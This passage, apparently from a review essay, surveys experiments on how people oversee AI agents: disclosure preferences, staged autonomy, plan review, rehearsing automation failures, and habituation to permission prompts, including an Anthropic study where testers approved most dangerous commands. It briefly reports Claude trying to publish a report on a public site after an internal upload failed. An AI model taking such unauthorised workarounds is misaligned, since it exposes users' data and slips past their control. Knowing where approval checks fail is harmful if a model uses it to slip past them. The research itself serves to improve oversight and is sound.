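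Overall, people were no less willing to accept a message when an agent sent it, but they were less tolerant of messages that identified someone. When a sender shared their own information, recipients' acceptance of fully identifiable messages was 28 to 30 percentage points lower if an agent did the sharing. When the information was about a third person, it was 13 to 15 points lower. But recipients were 14 to 16 points more willing to accept detailed messages about an unnamed third person. These breakdowns come from an exploratory analysis, though the researchers had predicted the stronger reaction to identifying details, and it appeared for both senders' own information and other people's.

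This weakens the case for letting an agent share whatever its user would share. Senders were about 24 points less willing to have an agent share their own named information than to share it themselves, except in the most detailed version, where the difference was not significant. An agent that learns its limits from a user's sent mail could therefore share more than the user wants. Recipients also changed their judgements, although they hadn't chosen to use an agent and have no settings to adjust. Guo and colleagues argue that the user should not be the only one who decides what the agent discloses, especially when the information belongs to someone else.

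### An agent that asks only about sensitive messages

The disclosures that participants could approve in both vignette studies were hypothetical. *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the situation more real by using participants' own information. Each of 450 people in the United States provided three facts suitable for a work meeting or a family travel discussion, and three that they would not want the others there to know. An agent then spoke for them in a live text chat with two simulated colleagues or relatives.

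The researchers gave the agent all six facts, only the three suitable ones, or none. They also varied its autonomy. Participants approved or edited every message, watched the agent send everything, or had an agent that sent most messages itself but consulted them about any that a second model had flagged as sensitive. The last arrangement resembles the modes in ChatGPT and Kiro that consult the user about only some actions. Each of the nine combinations had 50 participants.

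Among participants whose agent knew their private facts, those with the selective agent reported less privacy concern (by 0.79 points on a seven-point scale) and more trust (by 0.49) than those who approved every message. They also felt more in control, although they decided on fewer messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval tires people and gives them responsibility without support. Tiredness seems unlikely to explain much here, because the agent sent only about five messages. People may instead be reassured that the system detects sensitive material. Full autonomy led to about the same concern and trust as approving every message.

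The benefit disappeared when the agent had nothing private to reveal. When the agent knew nothing about the user, the reported effects add up to about one point more privacy concern with the selective agent than with full approval. When it knew only the suitable facts, there was almost no difference. A likely reason is that the selective agent had nothing to ask about, so participants watched it send messages in their name without being consulted.

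All 150 participants whose agent had access to their private facts saw at least one of those facts in its messages, but only 94 reported seeing anything sensitive. The other 37% overlooked information that they had marked as private a few minutes earlier. The selective agent made people feel more in control, but there is no sign that it helped them stop more leaks. With that agent, 34 of 50 people noticed sensitive information and 28 removed at least some of it. When people approved every message, 31 noticed and 30 removed some. These counts give little support to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that selective questions improve oversight as well as how people feel about it.

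The test also favored the selective agent. The researchers replaced 11 participants because the detector had missed private information and never given them a correct reminder. Real users would experience those failures. Because the researchers assigned the level of autonomy, the experiment shows how people react to each level but not which one they would choose.

### Concrete cases compared with general instructions

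None of these experiments had a second group state their limits in general terms, so they cannot show that concrete cases produce better limits. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) makes that comparison for other kinds of preference. In the study, 388 people had five minutes to tell GPT-4 what they wanted. Some wrote a paragraph of instructions. Others judged edge cases that the model invented, or answered its yes-or-no or open-ended questions. The model then predicted how each person would judge new examples.

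The tasks were recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which strings of text count as valid email addresses. The interactive methods did better than written instructions in six of ten comparisons of final accuracy, and in seven of ten when the researchers also counted how quickly the model learned. People generally found the interactive methods no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less demanding. In the email task, predictions based on written instructions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

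An agent's user could easily make the same mistake, writing "never delete anything from a real person" and then being glad to lose a three-year-old "running late" message. But the only method that beat written instructions in every setting was yes-or-no questions. Many of these were quite general, such as whether the person enjoys reading about health, so the results do not show that concreteness is what helped. Being asked may matter more than being shown a case, because a question brings up something the person would not have thought to mention.

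Li and colleagues' scoring of the methods is also biased, because it treats people's judgements of individual examples as the truth and measures everything else against them. That is reasonable for articles, where the goal is to predict what someone will want to read, but less clearly right for limits. A person may rule out all spending after midnight because they expect to approve a purchase at the time and regret it later, so a later choice that contradicts the rule may be a mistake.

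Later work found that examples are sometimes a worse way to communicate preferences. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), participants built personal filters for online comments by labelling examples, writing rules or writing prompts for a language model. They considered labelling the least straightforward way to express a preference they already had, and one complained that it took 50 small decisions. Rules were easiest when people had a definite topic or event in mind, and prompts handled complicated preferences better. A user who already knows that the agent must never email an ex-husband should be able to say so without waiting for a relevant example.

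Concrete cases are more useful when people are still forming their preferences. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people used an agent for advance care planning, which means deciding what medical treatment one would want if unable to speak for oneself. They worked through five scenarios and could change their stated preferences between scenarios. Their lifestyle values stayed mostly stable, but their goals of care and their views on pain and cost shifted more, especially after a scenario raised a new dilemma, such as whether a condition was reversible. With so few people and no comparison group, it is hard to tell whether the scenarios helped them discover what they wanted or swayed them.

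### The closest test for agents

None of these direct comparisons concerns how much an agent may do alone. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest. In the experiment, 113 people without a professional software background first judged two example actions in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They then supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of these actions went beyond what the task required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

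One group approved or refused every action, and another decided only on the actions that a model passed on to them. A third group, of 35 people, first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, even though they had just seen concrete examples. A category like "delete something" may be too broad for a firm "allow" or "never".

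Participants who set rules blocked about 40% of the unneeded actions, while those who decided on every action blocked about 60%. Most of the unneeded actions that went through in the rules group were ones a participant approved when asked. Yan recruited some participants later for the rules group alone, so assignment to the groups was not fully random.

The experiment also provides a rare check on whether hypothetical answers match later decisions. In the two groups without rules, what participants had said about an example matched what later happened with the same action only about 75% of the time, even though the whole session took about 11 minutes on average. In the group that saw only some of the actions, the model's decisions explain part of the mismatch. But the group that decided everything itself had no higher a match rate, which suggests that people often judge an action differently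 when it comes up in the middle of a task. This day was also a simulation, so the mismatch could be larger with a real mailbox and real money.

Because every participant saw the examples, the experiment cannot show whether the examples improved anyone's rules or later decisions. A simple test would be to have half of the participants skip the examples and go straight to the rules.

### Choosing the cases and generalising from them

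Any setup procedure based on scenarios depends on who picks the scenarios. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) chose theirs with unusual care in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They asked 289 US adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, which they checked against the categories of the American Time Use Survey. They drew the tasks from common uses of generative AI and demonstrations of agents acting independently, and added medical and mental-health tasks because those matter to the public even though few people use AI for them yet.

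Their results can depend heavily on the choice of scenario. Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted relatively little automation in physical health, where one of the tasks was suggesting a diagnosis from symptoms. In Wu and colleagues' study, health and fitness had the second-highest rate of "always share", but the tools there included a fitness tracker and a hospital booking service. Wheeler and colleagues also asked about handing over a task, while Wu and colleagues asked about sharing data. A designer who had read only one of these studies could set a default for "health" that conflicts with the other's findings.

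Each of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents judged one task per area. This is enough to compare areas across a population but gives little information about any one person's limits. If a user approved three randomly chosen deletions, that would not rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that they would refuse 60% of similar deletions. Even 20 approvals in a row would not rule out that they would refuse one in eight.

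Carefully chosen cases can do better if a user's willingness falls steadily as the stakes rise. Someone who won't let the agent delete an expired advertisement would then also refuse to let it delete a signed lease, so there is no need to ask about the lease. The most informative cases are those near the point where the user's answer changes from yes to no, which is the reason for inventing edge cases. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this approach has limits, because detail and identifiability affected acceptance separately. Someone may accept a detailed message about an unnamed friend but reject a vague one that names her. Cases that varied only the amount of detail would miss this person's objection to naming the friend.

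During setup, the software could therefore use concrete cases to check a general instruction without replacing it. If a user writes "archive old newsletters", the software could show five messages that the instruction would archive and five that it would almost archive but leave in the inbox, including a receipt that arrived inside a newsletter. The user could then correct the instruction before the agent acted. No experiment described here has tested this method for setting an agent's limits, and it would fail if the user misunderstood the task, as many of Wu and colleagues' participants did when they shared data they wrongly thought the task needed.

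## Experiments on staged setup and practice runs

In a practice run, the user sees the agent act, or fail, while mistakes are still harmless. A small example is showing the user which messages a new rule would archive. Staged setup means granting functions or authority a step at a time. A mail agent might only label messages in its first week, archive them in its second and start deleting in its third. Staged setup often doubles as practice, because a week of labelling also shows the user how the agent sorts mail. But a user can practise without stages, by testing every function at once on a copy of the mailbox, or grant authority in stages and learn nothing because they never look at what the agent did.

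Much of the evidence comes from studies of how people learn to use or supervise a machine, conducted with word processors, simulated control rooms and driving simulators. Applying it to AI agents is an inference. The strongest evidence on AI agents concerns one kind of preview, a plan that the user reviews before the agent starts.

### Blocking functions for beginners

The best-known experiment on staged setup is reported in Carroll and Carrithers's *Training wheels in a user interface* (1984). Beginners learned a commercial word processor using a version that blocked new users' typical and most troublesome errors. They learned substantially faster than a control group using the full program and did better on a comprehension test afterwards. The control group spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that the training version blocked.

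The lost time probably explains much of the difference in speed. The comprehension result is more surprising, because people who never get into trouble might have understood the program less well. In *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, Carroll and Carrithers reported that the restricted version made learning more efficient in two experiments, one with people who learned by doing and one with people who learned by the book. The benefit also seems to outlast the restrictions, since later learners who moved from training wheels to the full program did better there too.

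In *Prompting, feedback and error correction in the design of a scenario machine*, Carroll and Kay restricted beginners even further, to a single path through the word processor's functions. They built four versions with different kinds of prompts, feedback and automatic correction. Overall, people who trained on these versions had an advantage in getting started over those who trained on the commercial program. The version that combined prompts with automatic correction was particularly efficient.

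These experiments concern people learning to operate software, where the learner makes the mistakes. The user of a mail agent already knows how to delete a message and has to find out whether the agent can be trusted to do it. Blocking deletion for a month keeps the mail safe, but the user never sees which messages the agent would have deleted. A month of good archiving is weak evidence of how well the agent would delete, because an agent that treats every message older than a year as clutter may archive adequately but would delete many messages the user needs.

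Carroll and Carrithers blocked the errors that users typically made, which may be the more useful lesson for agents, because users also make errors when they grant an agent authority. One likely error is clicking "always allow" in the first session when they meant to approve a single action. Software could hide standing permissions until the user has answered a few individual requests. This would be closer to the original training wheels than a temporary ban on deletion, although the word processor experiments cannot show whether it would improve users' later choices.

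### Choosing a level and changing it

Staged setup also requires someone to decide when the next stage begins. In adaptable automation, the user chooses the level of automation and can change it, whereas in adaptive automation the system changes it. The permission modes in coding agents and ChatGPT's four levels for connected apps are both adaptable.

The case for adaptable automation is that users know things the software cannot observe, such as that this week's mail is about a house purchase. However, it requires users to notice that conditions have changed and respond, often when they are already busy.

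In the laboratory study *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much information an automated system gave about itself. Greater transparency helped people use the automation more accurately, but letting them choose the level made them no more accurate than giving them a fixed one. This weakens the assumption that people who can adjust a setting will find the one that helps them most. However, a choice about authority may work differently from a choice about information, and people may value control for its own sake, even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

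*Teaming with Technology*, a review of adaptive automation in industrial work, reports that leaving the decision to the system reliably reduces operators' workload and moderately improves performance and safety, but also carries risks. Trust develops better when the system responds to events or to the operator's condition, makes the change visible and lets the operator override it quickly. When the system switches in response to performance, and does so opaquely or at a bad time, it can erode trust, narrow the operator's attention and make it harder to keep up skills.

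An AI agent that gained wider authority after a run of successes would be switching in response to performance, so by analogy with the industrial evidence, it should announce the change and let the user reverse it immediately. Two of the learning systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed would not meet this standard.

Users could also set an agent's authority by the kind of work instead of by the agent's record. In *Adapt and Overcome*, 103 people judged ten vignettes about how autonomous an AI teammate should be during incident response, and 22 of them were interviewed afterwards. Their answers supported setting the AI's autonomy separately for each phase of the work, based on how formal the team's procedures were and how predictable its tasks were. For a mailbox, this might mean letting the agent handle newsletters without asking, but requiring it to ask again once the user starts buying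 a house. These were opinions about imagined teammates, so they do not show whether people would actually lower an agent's autonomy when the work became less predictable.

### Reviewing an AI agent's plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Microsoft agent that writes a plan, lets the user edit it and starts only when the user accepts it. In one example, a user asks the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might sensibly plan to search Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger can correct the plan before the agent wastes time. Mozannar and colleagues also expect that agreeing on a plan will let users watch the agent less closely while it works.

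*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing in a controlled experiment. Its agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, carried out six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The 248 participants first completed a tutorial with one example task, checking a bank balance. One group could then edit the agent's plan, a second could correct its actions as it carried the plan out, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. Each group had 60 to 64 people. The agent's original plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

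For each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted an answer as right if the person trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, every group was right about half the time. Someone who trusted all six original plans would also have been right half the time, and most people came close to doing that. Depending on the group and the task, 75% to 97% of answers were right when the original plan was good, compared with 3% to 27% when it was flawed. The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, such as paying a credit card bill, so a sense of risk did not make participants suspicious enough. Editing the plans did not improve their judgement either.

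The next table shows the average plan quality, scored out of 5, and the percentage of participants whose task ended with the right result.

| Task | Original plan | Plan after editing | Right result: user changed nothing | User could edit the plan | User could correct actions | User could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
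| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plan clearly helped only with the currency exchange. The agent could carry out one action per step, but its plan put two transactions into a single step, so it always missed one of them. Participants who were allowed to edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, but about nine in ten of them still got the wrong result.

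All three of the correct plans got worse on average. The largest drop was in the alarm task, where the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when participants could edit the plan but not correct the agent's later actions. Across all six tasks, none of the differences in success between the groups was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that involving people makes the results worse overall, only that it doesn't automatically improve them. People who edited plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

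Some of the harm from editing may be due to the system tested, which required plans in a strict format and used GPT-3.5-turbo. Current agents might handle clumsy edits better, but they also write better plans, so users have less to fix. He and colleagues excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, so the harm from editing may be somewhat greater than the table suggests.

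For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. A better plan would not have prevented this. Only participants who could correct the agent's actions had much chance of catching the error, and even they caught it less than a quarter of the time. This is evidence against the idea that people can pay less attention once they have agreed to a plan. For example, a plan to "archive old newsletters" can be exactly what the user wants, but the agent may still misjudge which messages are newsletters.

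People who had used automated assistants more reported more trust in the agent and were slightly worse at telling whether it had carried out the tasks correctly. The correlation was weak (about −0.2) and does not show that experience caused the difference, but it offers no support for the idea that ordinary use teaches people when to be suspicious.

A user study by Mozannar and colleagues helps explain why people accept plans so readily. They observed 12 people for an hour each, all of whom had some familiarity with agents but had never used Magentic-UI. The participants watched a demonstration, supervised one task for practice and then ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They liked reviewing plans, and many edited them to add their preferences. One participant said they were "generally quite lenient on the plans" on first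 use because they didn't have a clear idea of what the system would do. If plan approval is the first stage of setup, users have to judge plans when they know least about the agent.

Ten of the 12 also tried to change the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. Evidently they had not thought of everything beforehand. They did not always act on the problems they noticed, though. One participant saw that the agent was not taking the aquarium prices from the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

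By the end of the hour, many participants had definite opinions about when the agent should ask. Six thought it did not need approval to add an item to a shopping cart, while four wanted approval before payment. On a settings page, users have to make this kind of distinction before they have seen the agent work, but they could make it after a practice run instead. The study had 12 participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the hour of use changed their answers.

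The large accuracy gains in *Magentic-UI* come from a separate test in which a second language model played the user, with notes on how to solve each task. The agent's success on 162 test questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. But the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, so the test is weak evidence on whether reviewing plans helps real people.

In Claude Code, accepting a plan can also switch the session to auto mode. The results of He et al. suggest that a plausible plan is a poor basis for deciding to make that switch, although only usage records can show how often people reject plans when their own work is at stake.

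### Rehearsing a machine's failures

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested a different kind of preparation with an older type of system, letting people experience a machine's failures before those failures counted. Participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. They could check the aid at any time by clicking on gauges and graphs, but they also had two smaller tasks to do.

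Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the diagnostic aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail. During this training, the aid raised no alarm for two of ten faults in one group, and the experimenter told participants afterwards whether they had spotted those two faults. The aid worked perfectly for the other group.

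The 100-minute test followed in the same session. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, then missed the tenth. Of the people who had only received a warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The trained group had also been checking more while nothing seemed wrong, with about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

The trained group's advantage did not last beyond that first miss. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the trained group failed to notice. The warned group had learned as much from one real failure as the trained group had from rehearsing. Rehearsing is therefore more valuable when the first failure would do more harm. A user whose agent wrongly archives a newsletter can move it back and learn from the mistake, but a user whose agent permanently deletes the only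 copy of a contract cannot recover it.

The warning alone had very little effect, even though the participants were engineering students who had heard it shortly before the test. If the same is true of AI agents, a notice that the agent can make mistakes will not prepare people for the first serious mistake. But the groups were tiny. The percentages for the first miss correspond to about eight people out of ten and two out of eleven, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

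### Whether practice reaches other failures

In the final fault of the same experiment, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, a failure that no participant had rehearsed. Overall, 74% of participants followed its advice. The group that had learned to watch for missed alarms did as badly at checking the diagnosis as the other group.

An earlier experiment in the same laboratory found the reverse. People who had seen the aid give false diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. But Bahner and colleagues report that these participants did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. They conclude that people judge each function separately and that training should include failures of every main function. Neither experiment found a spillover from one function to the other, but both had too few participants to rule out a modest one.

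A mail agent can fail in similar ways. It may propose archiving a message the user needs, a mistake that appears on the screen, like a false diagnosis. It may also never mention a message that needed a reply, which leaves the user nothing to approve, like a missed alarm. A practice run that showed only bad proposals might make users read proposals more carefully without prompting them to look for messages the agent had overlooked. This is an inference from a spacecraft simulator, but if it holds, a designer would need to list the ways an agent can fail and include each important one in the practice run.

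A larger experiment supports rehearsing failures when the later failure is of the same kind. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students on a newer version of the simulation. All of them were warned to check the aid and had a short practice trial in which it was always right. In half of the groups, the aid then gave a false diagnosis at the start of the main session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a false diagnosis at the end of the session.

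| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | People who followed the final false diagnosis: no earlier failure | With an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

An early failure made a later mistake about four times less likely. However, only two people made the mistake after an early failure, compared with nine without one. The difference is barely statistically significant on an exact test (*p* = 0.049), so the true effect could be much smaller. In the two groups that worked for about two hours, people who had seen an early failure looked at 97% of the information they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and this gap lasted throughout the session. Neither experiment tested whether people were still checking on a later day.

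Five of the 11 people who followed the final false diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to recognize that it was wrong. When questioned afterwards, most of the five seemed not to have taken that information in properly. Software for AI agents therefore cannot measure a user's attention simply by recording whether they opened the details before approving.

The results also help to interpret *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that is pessimistic about training. The review concludes that experts and beginners both show complacency, meaning they check an automated system too little, and that simple practice cannot overcome it. It also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent people from following bad automated advice. Working with a reliable aid is simple practice, whereas the early failure in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment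 was a surprise that exposed a specific weakness, and even that only reduced the errors.

According to the review, complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. This is a concern for designers of AI agents because many of Mozannar and colleagues' participants wanted to run agents in the background while doing something else. A rehearsal in which the user gives the agent their full attention would leave out the competing tasks that make failures easy to miss.

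### Practice in taking back control of a car

Researchers use driving simulators to test a related skill. The car drives itself until it reaches a situation it cannot handle, then signals the driver to take over. Across 129 studies, the average time drivers needed to take over ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers tended to respond faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they were not holding a device or looking at something unrelated to driving.

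Part of the improvement may come from drivers knowing, after one takeover, that the experiment includes them, and perhaps waiting for the next. On a real road, months may pass between takeovers, so a second attempt twenty minutes after the first is an easy test of learning. Speed is also only part of the task, because a driver can grab the wheel quickly and steer badly.

Training can affect where drivers look as well as how fast they react. In a simulator experiment with 48 novice drivers, one group received a baseline programme, a second learned about automation and worked on their attitude towards it, and a third also trained in how to behave during a takeover. The third group benefited most and, among other benefits, scanned a wider area. However, the scanning result was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), and each group had only about 16 people. The experiment fits the Berlin finding that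 telling people about a machine's limits achieves less than having them deal with those limits.

Taking over from an AI agent differs from taking over an automated car because most agents can wait for the user. The harder part is working out what the agent has already done. Some of Mozannar and colleagues' participants had trouble with this when they returned to a task that had been running in the background. A useful drill would interrupt the agent halfway through cleaning up a mailbox and have the user find out which messages had moved, undo one mistake and decide whether to let the agent continue. Driving studies support practising before the need arises, but their reaction-time measurements are almost no guide to how well people do this kind of work.

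### Smooth practice and earned authority

If everything goes well during practice, the user may come away too confident. Reichenbach and colleagues found some support for this. Among people who saw no early failure, trust in the aid rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then fell sharply when the aid made a mistake. People who saw an early failure lost trust at once and regained some as the aid kept working correctly, but their trust never reached the other group's level.

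The effect on behaviour is less clear. Among people who saw no early failure, those who saw 20 correct diagnoses followed the final false one less often than those who saw five (three people against six), the opposite of what we would expect if every success made people more careless. Overall, the number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect, and the length of a smooth run mattered less than whether a failure had interrupted it. Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop, so the result gives little reassurance about an agent that works well for six months.

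When permissions are granted gradually, an agent can also appear more reliable because the user isn't paying attention. Suppose that software gives an agent standing permission to delete once the user has approved its first 20 deletions, and that the agent is wrong one time in 20. A user who reads every request and catches every mistake will approve all 20 about 36% of the time. If the user approves half of the requests unread, this rises to about 60%, and if the user reads none of them, the agent will always get the permission. If the count restarts after each refusal, even the attentive user will eventually grant it.

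The experiments only partly support Maes and Kozierok's hope that users would learn how an agent makes decisions if it started with little autonomy. People can learn from watching a system, but they learn most when it visibly fails, and they may learn only about that kind of failure. They learn much less from approving a series of correct actions, and may conclude that they should always approve.

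Practice on a copy of the mailbox could measure the user's attention separately from the agent's reliability. The software could include a few deliberate mistakes of different kinds and record which ones the user caught. Someone who approves half of all requests unread would catch all five of five planted mistakes only 3% of the time. Planting the mistakes only in a rehearsal, and identifying them afterwards, might reduce the loss of trust that Bainbridge expected from deliberate failures. The test would still overstate the user's attention, because people are likely to read more carefully in a ten-minute exercise than three months later, with forty other messages waiting.

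## Experiments on approving actions one at a time

A permission prompt can work correctly and still let a harmful action through. If the user has set email deletion to "ask", the agent waits for an answer before deleting anything, but the user may approve a harmful deletion. Researchers can test for this by mixing a harmful request in with ordinary ones and counting how many people refuse it.

### One dangerous command per session

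Anthropic published a test of this kind in August 2026 to argue for replacing prompts in Claude Code with an approval classifier. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage.

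The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that it allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
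| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human review would have added almost nothing to the classifier. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, where a second check would have mattered most, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

The table covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment does not show how often this one would have blocked a command the tester needed. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted on his blog that the classifier is better than constant approval, but noted that it would still have let 11% of the commands through. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to anything they could damage.

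In the earlier example of permanent deletion, which used invented figures, asking the user was never the best choice if they approved more than about 80% of requests without reading them. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Some may have read the command and missed the danger, but the prompt didn't stop those commands either.

People did much better than this in Yan's simulated day, where participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unneeded ones. The session was short, the actions were easy to understand, and more than a third were worth refusing, whereas Anthropic's testers each saw only one bad request, sometimes after 50 or more others. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but their results fit the idea that approval prompts work better when there are few of them and they should often be refused.

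### How the design may bias the result

Because an outside vendor ran the sessions, Anthropic had less opportunity to influence them. But Anthropic commissioned the study, built the classifier and had a new default to justify, and its article does not list the commands. If the commands came mainly from categories that the classifier's rules already covered, the 89% is too high, though that would not explain why people refused so few.

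The testers did not own the code, so they had little to lose. They might also have assumed that nobody would let a study do real damage. Both factors would make refusals rarer than in ordinary work. A project's owner would also find it easier to recognise a command that was out of place.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the effect of this is harder to predict. People tend to take more care when watched, so real users might refuse actions even less often. However, the testers did not know which behaviour the study measured, and any who thought it was their coding had a reason to approve prompts quickly and get on with the task.

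The study also used only one, obvious kind of dangerous event. The substituted command may have had nothing to do with the work in progress, whereas an agent's real mistakes often arise from its task. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public site instead. A user could easily mistake that for a sensible workaround, so 13.6% may overstate how often people catch such mistakes.

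A classifier with general safety rules should do best on obvious dangers. The experiment did not include actions that look harmless but that a particular user would object to, such as emailing an ex-husband. The user would know about the objection, but the classifier might not have that information, so the gap between 89% and 13.6% may not hold for such actions.

Some of these biases raise the measured refusal rate and others lower it, and the published figures are not enough to calculate the net effect. But the prompt could be an effective safeguard only if the testers' refusal rate were far below that of real users. Even if real users refused three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve almost 60% of plainly dangerous commands.

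### The decline during a session

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. The result may reflect habituation, the decline in attention that comes with repetition, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was randomized.

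Laboratory research suggests habituation may be part of the explanation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual theory, in which the brain forms a model of something when a person first sees it, then unconsciously compares later sights with that model. The brain's response weakens when they match and recovers when they differ. People can therefore pay less attention to prompts as they repeat, even if they intend to read every one.

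Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes the abstract of an earlier brain-imaging study by the same research group, which reported that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) then followed the decline over six exposures. Its 22 participants viewed 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, for three seconds at a time. Activity kept falling in most of the regions the researchers identified. Some regions responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screens, but their responses to both declined at a similar rate.

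Activity rose in brain areas that researchers associate with mind wandering, but participants still answered a simple question about the images on 96% of trials. Prompt answers are therefore poor evidence that someone is paying attention.

*Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes an experiment in which attention to a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. This need not be a mistake, since two seconds may be enough for a message one has already read. The danger comes when the content changes but the frame around it does not, as normally happens with an agent's permission prompts. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, summarised by Vance and colleagues, only 14% of people immediately noticed that a dialog's text had changed after a rapid series of repetitions.

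### Warnings over days and weeks

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so they could not show whether attention returns after a rest. Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half varied by gaining a symbol, turning red, shaking or growing.

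People's eyes settled on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. A rough calculation from the paper's estimates suggests that a night's rest restored about half of the attention lost during a day's repetitions. Attention to the varied warnings declined more slowly but did not recover any better overnight.

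To test behaviour, the researchers then had 102 students spend three weeks choosing three apps each weekday from an unfamiliar app store and installing them on their own phones. They told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that they could lose their course credit for installing too many dangerous apps.

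At first, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so habituation can occur even with few prompts.

Students might also have become careless because the risky apps never did any harm. An agent's user would reasonably draw the same lesson from experience. But this cannot explain the difference between the groups, since the apps were equally harmless in both. At the end, the students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average.

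This experiment is closer to an agent's permission settings than the brain scans are, because the students enforced a rule they knew on their own phones. However, the researchers set the rule, and each request listed its permissions in ordinary language. The students also started at 87%, far above any figure in Anthropic's study.

### What repetition leaves unexplained

Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, and that rate later rose by about 12 percentage points. Habituation within the session therefore cannot account for most of the failures, though some testers may have arrived with habits from earlier work with agents.

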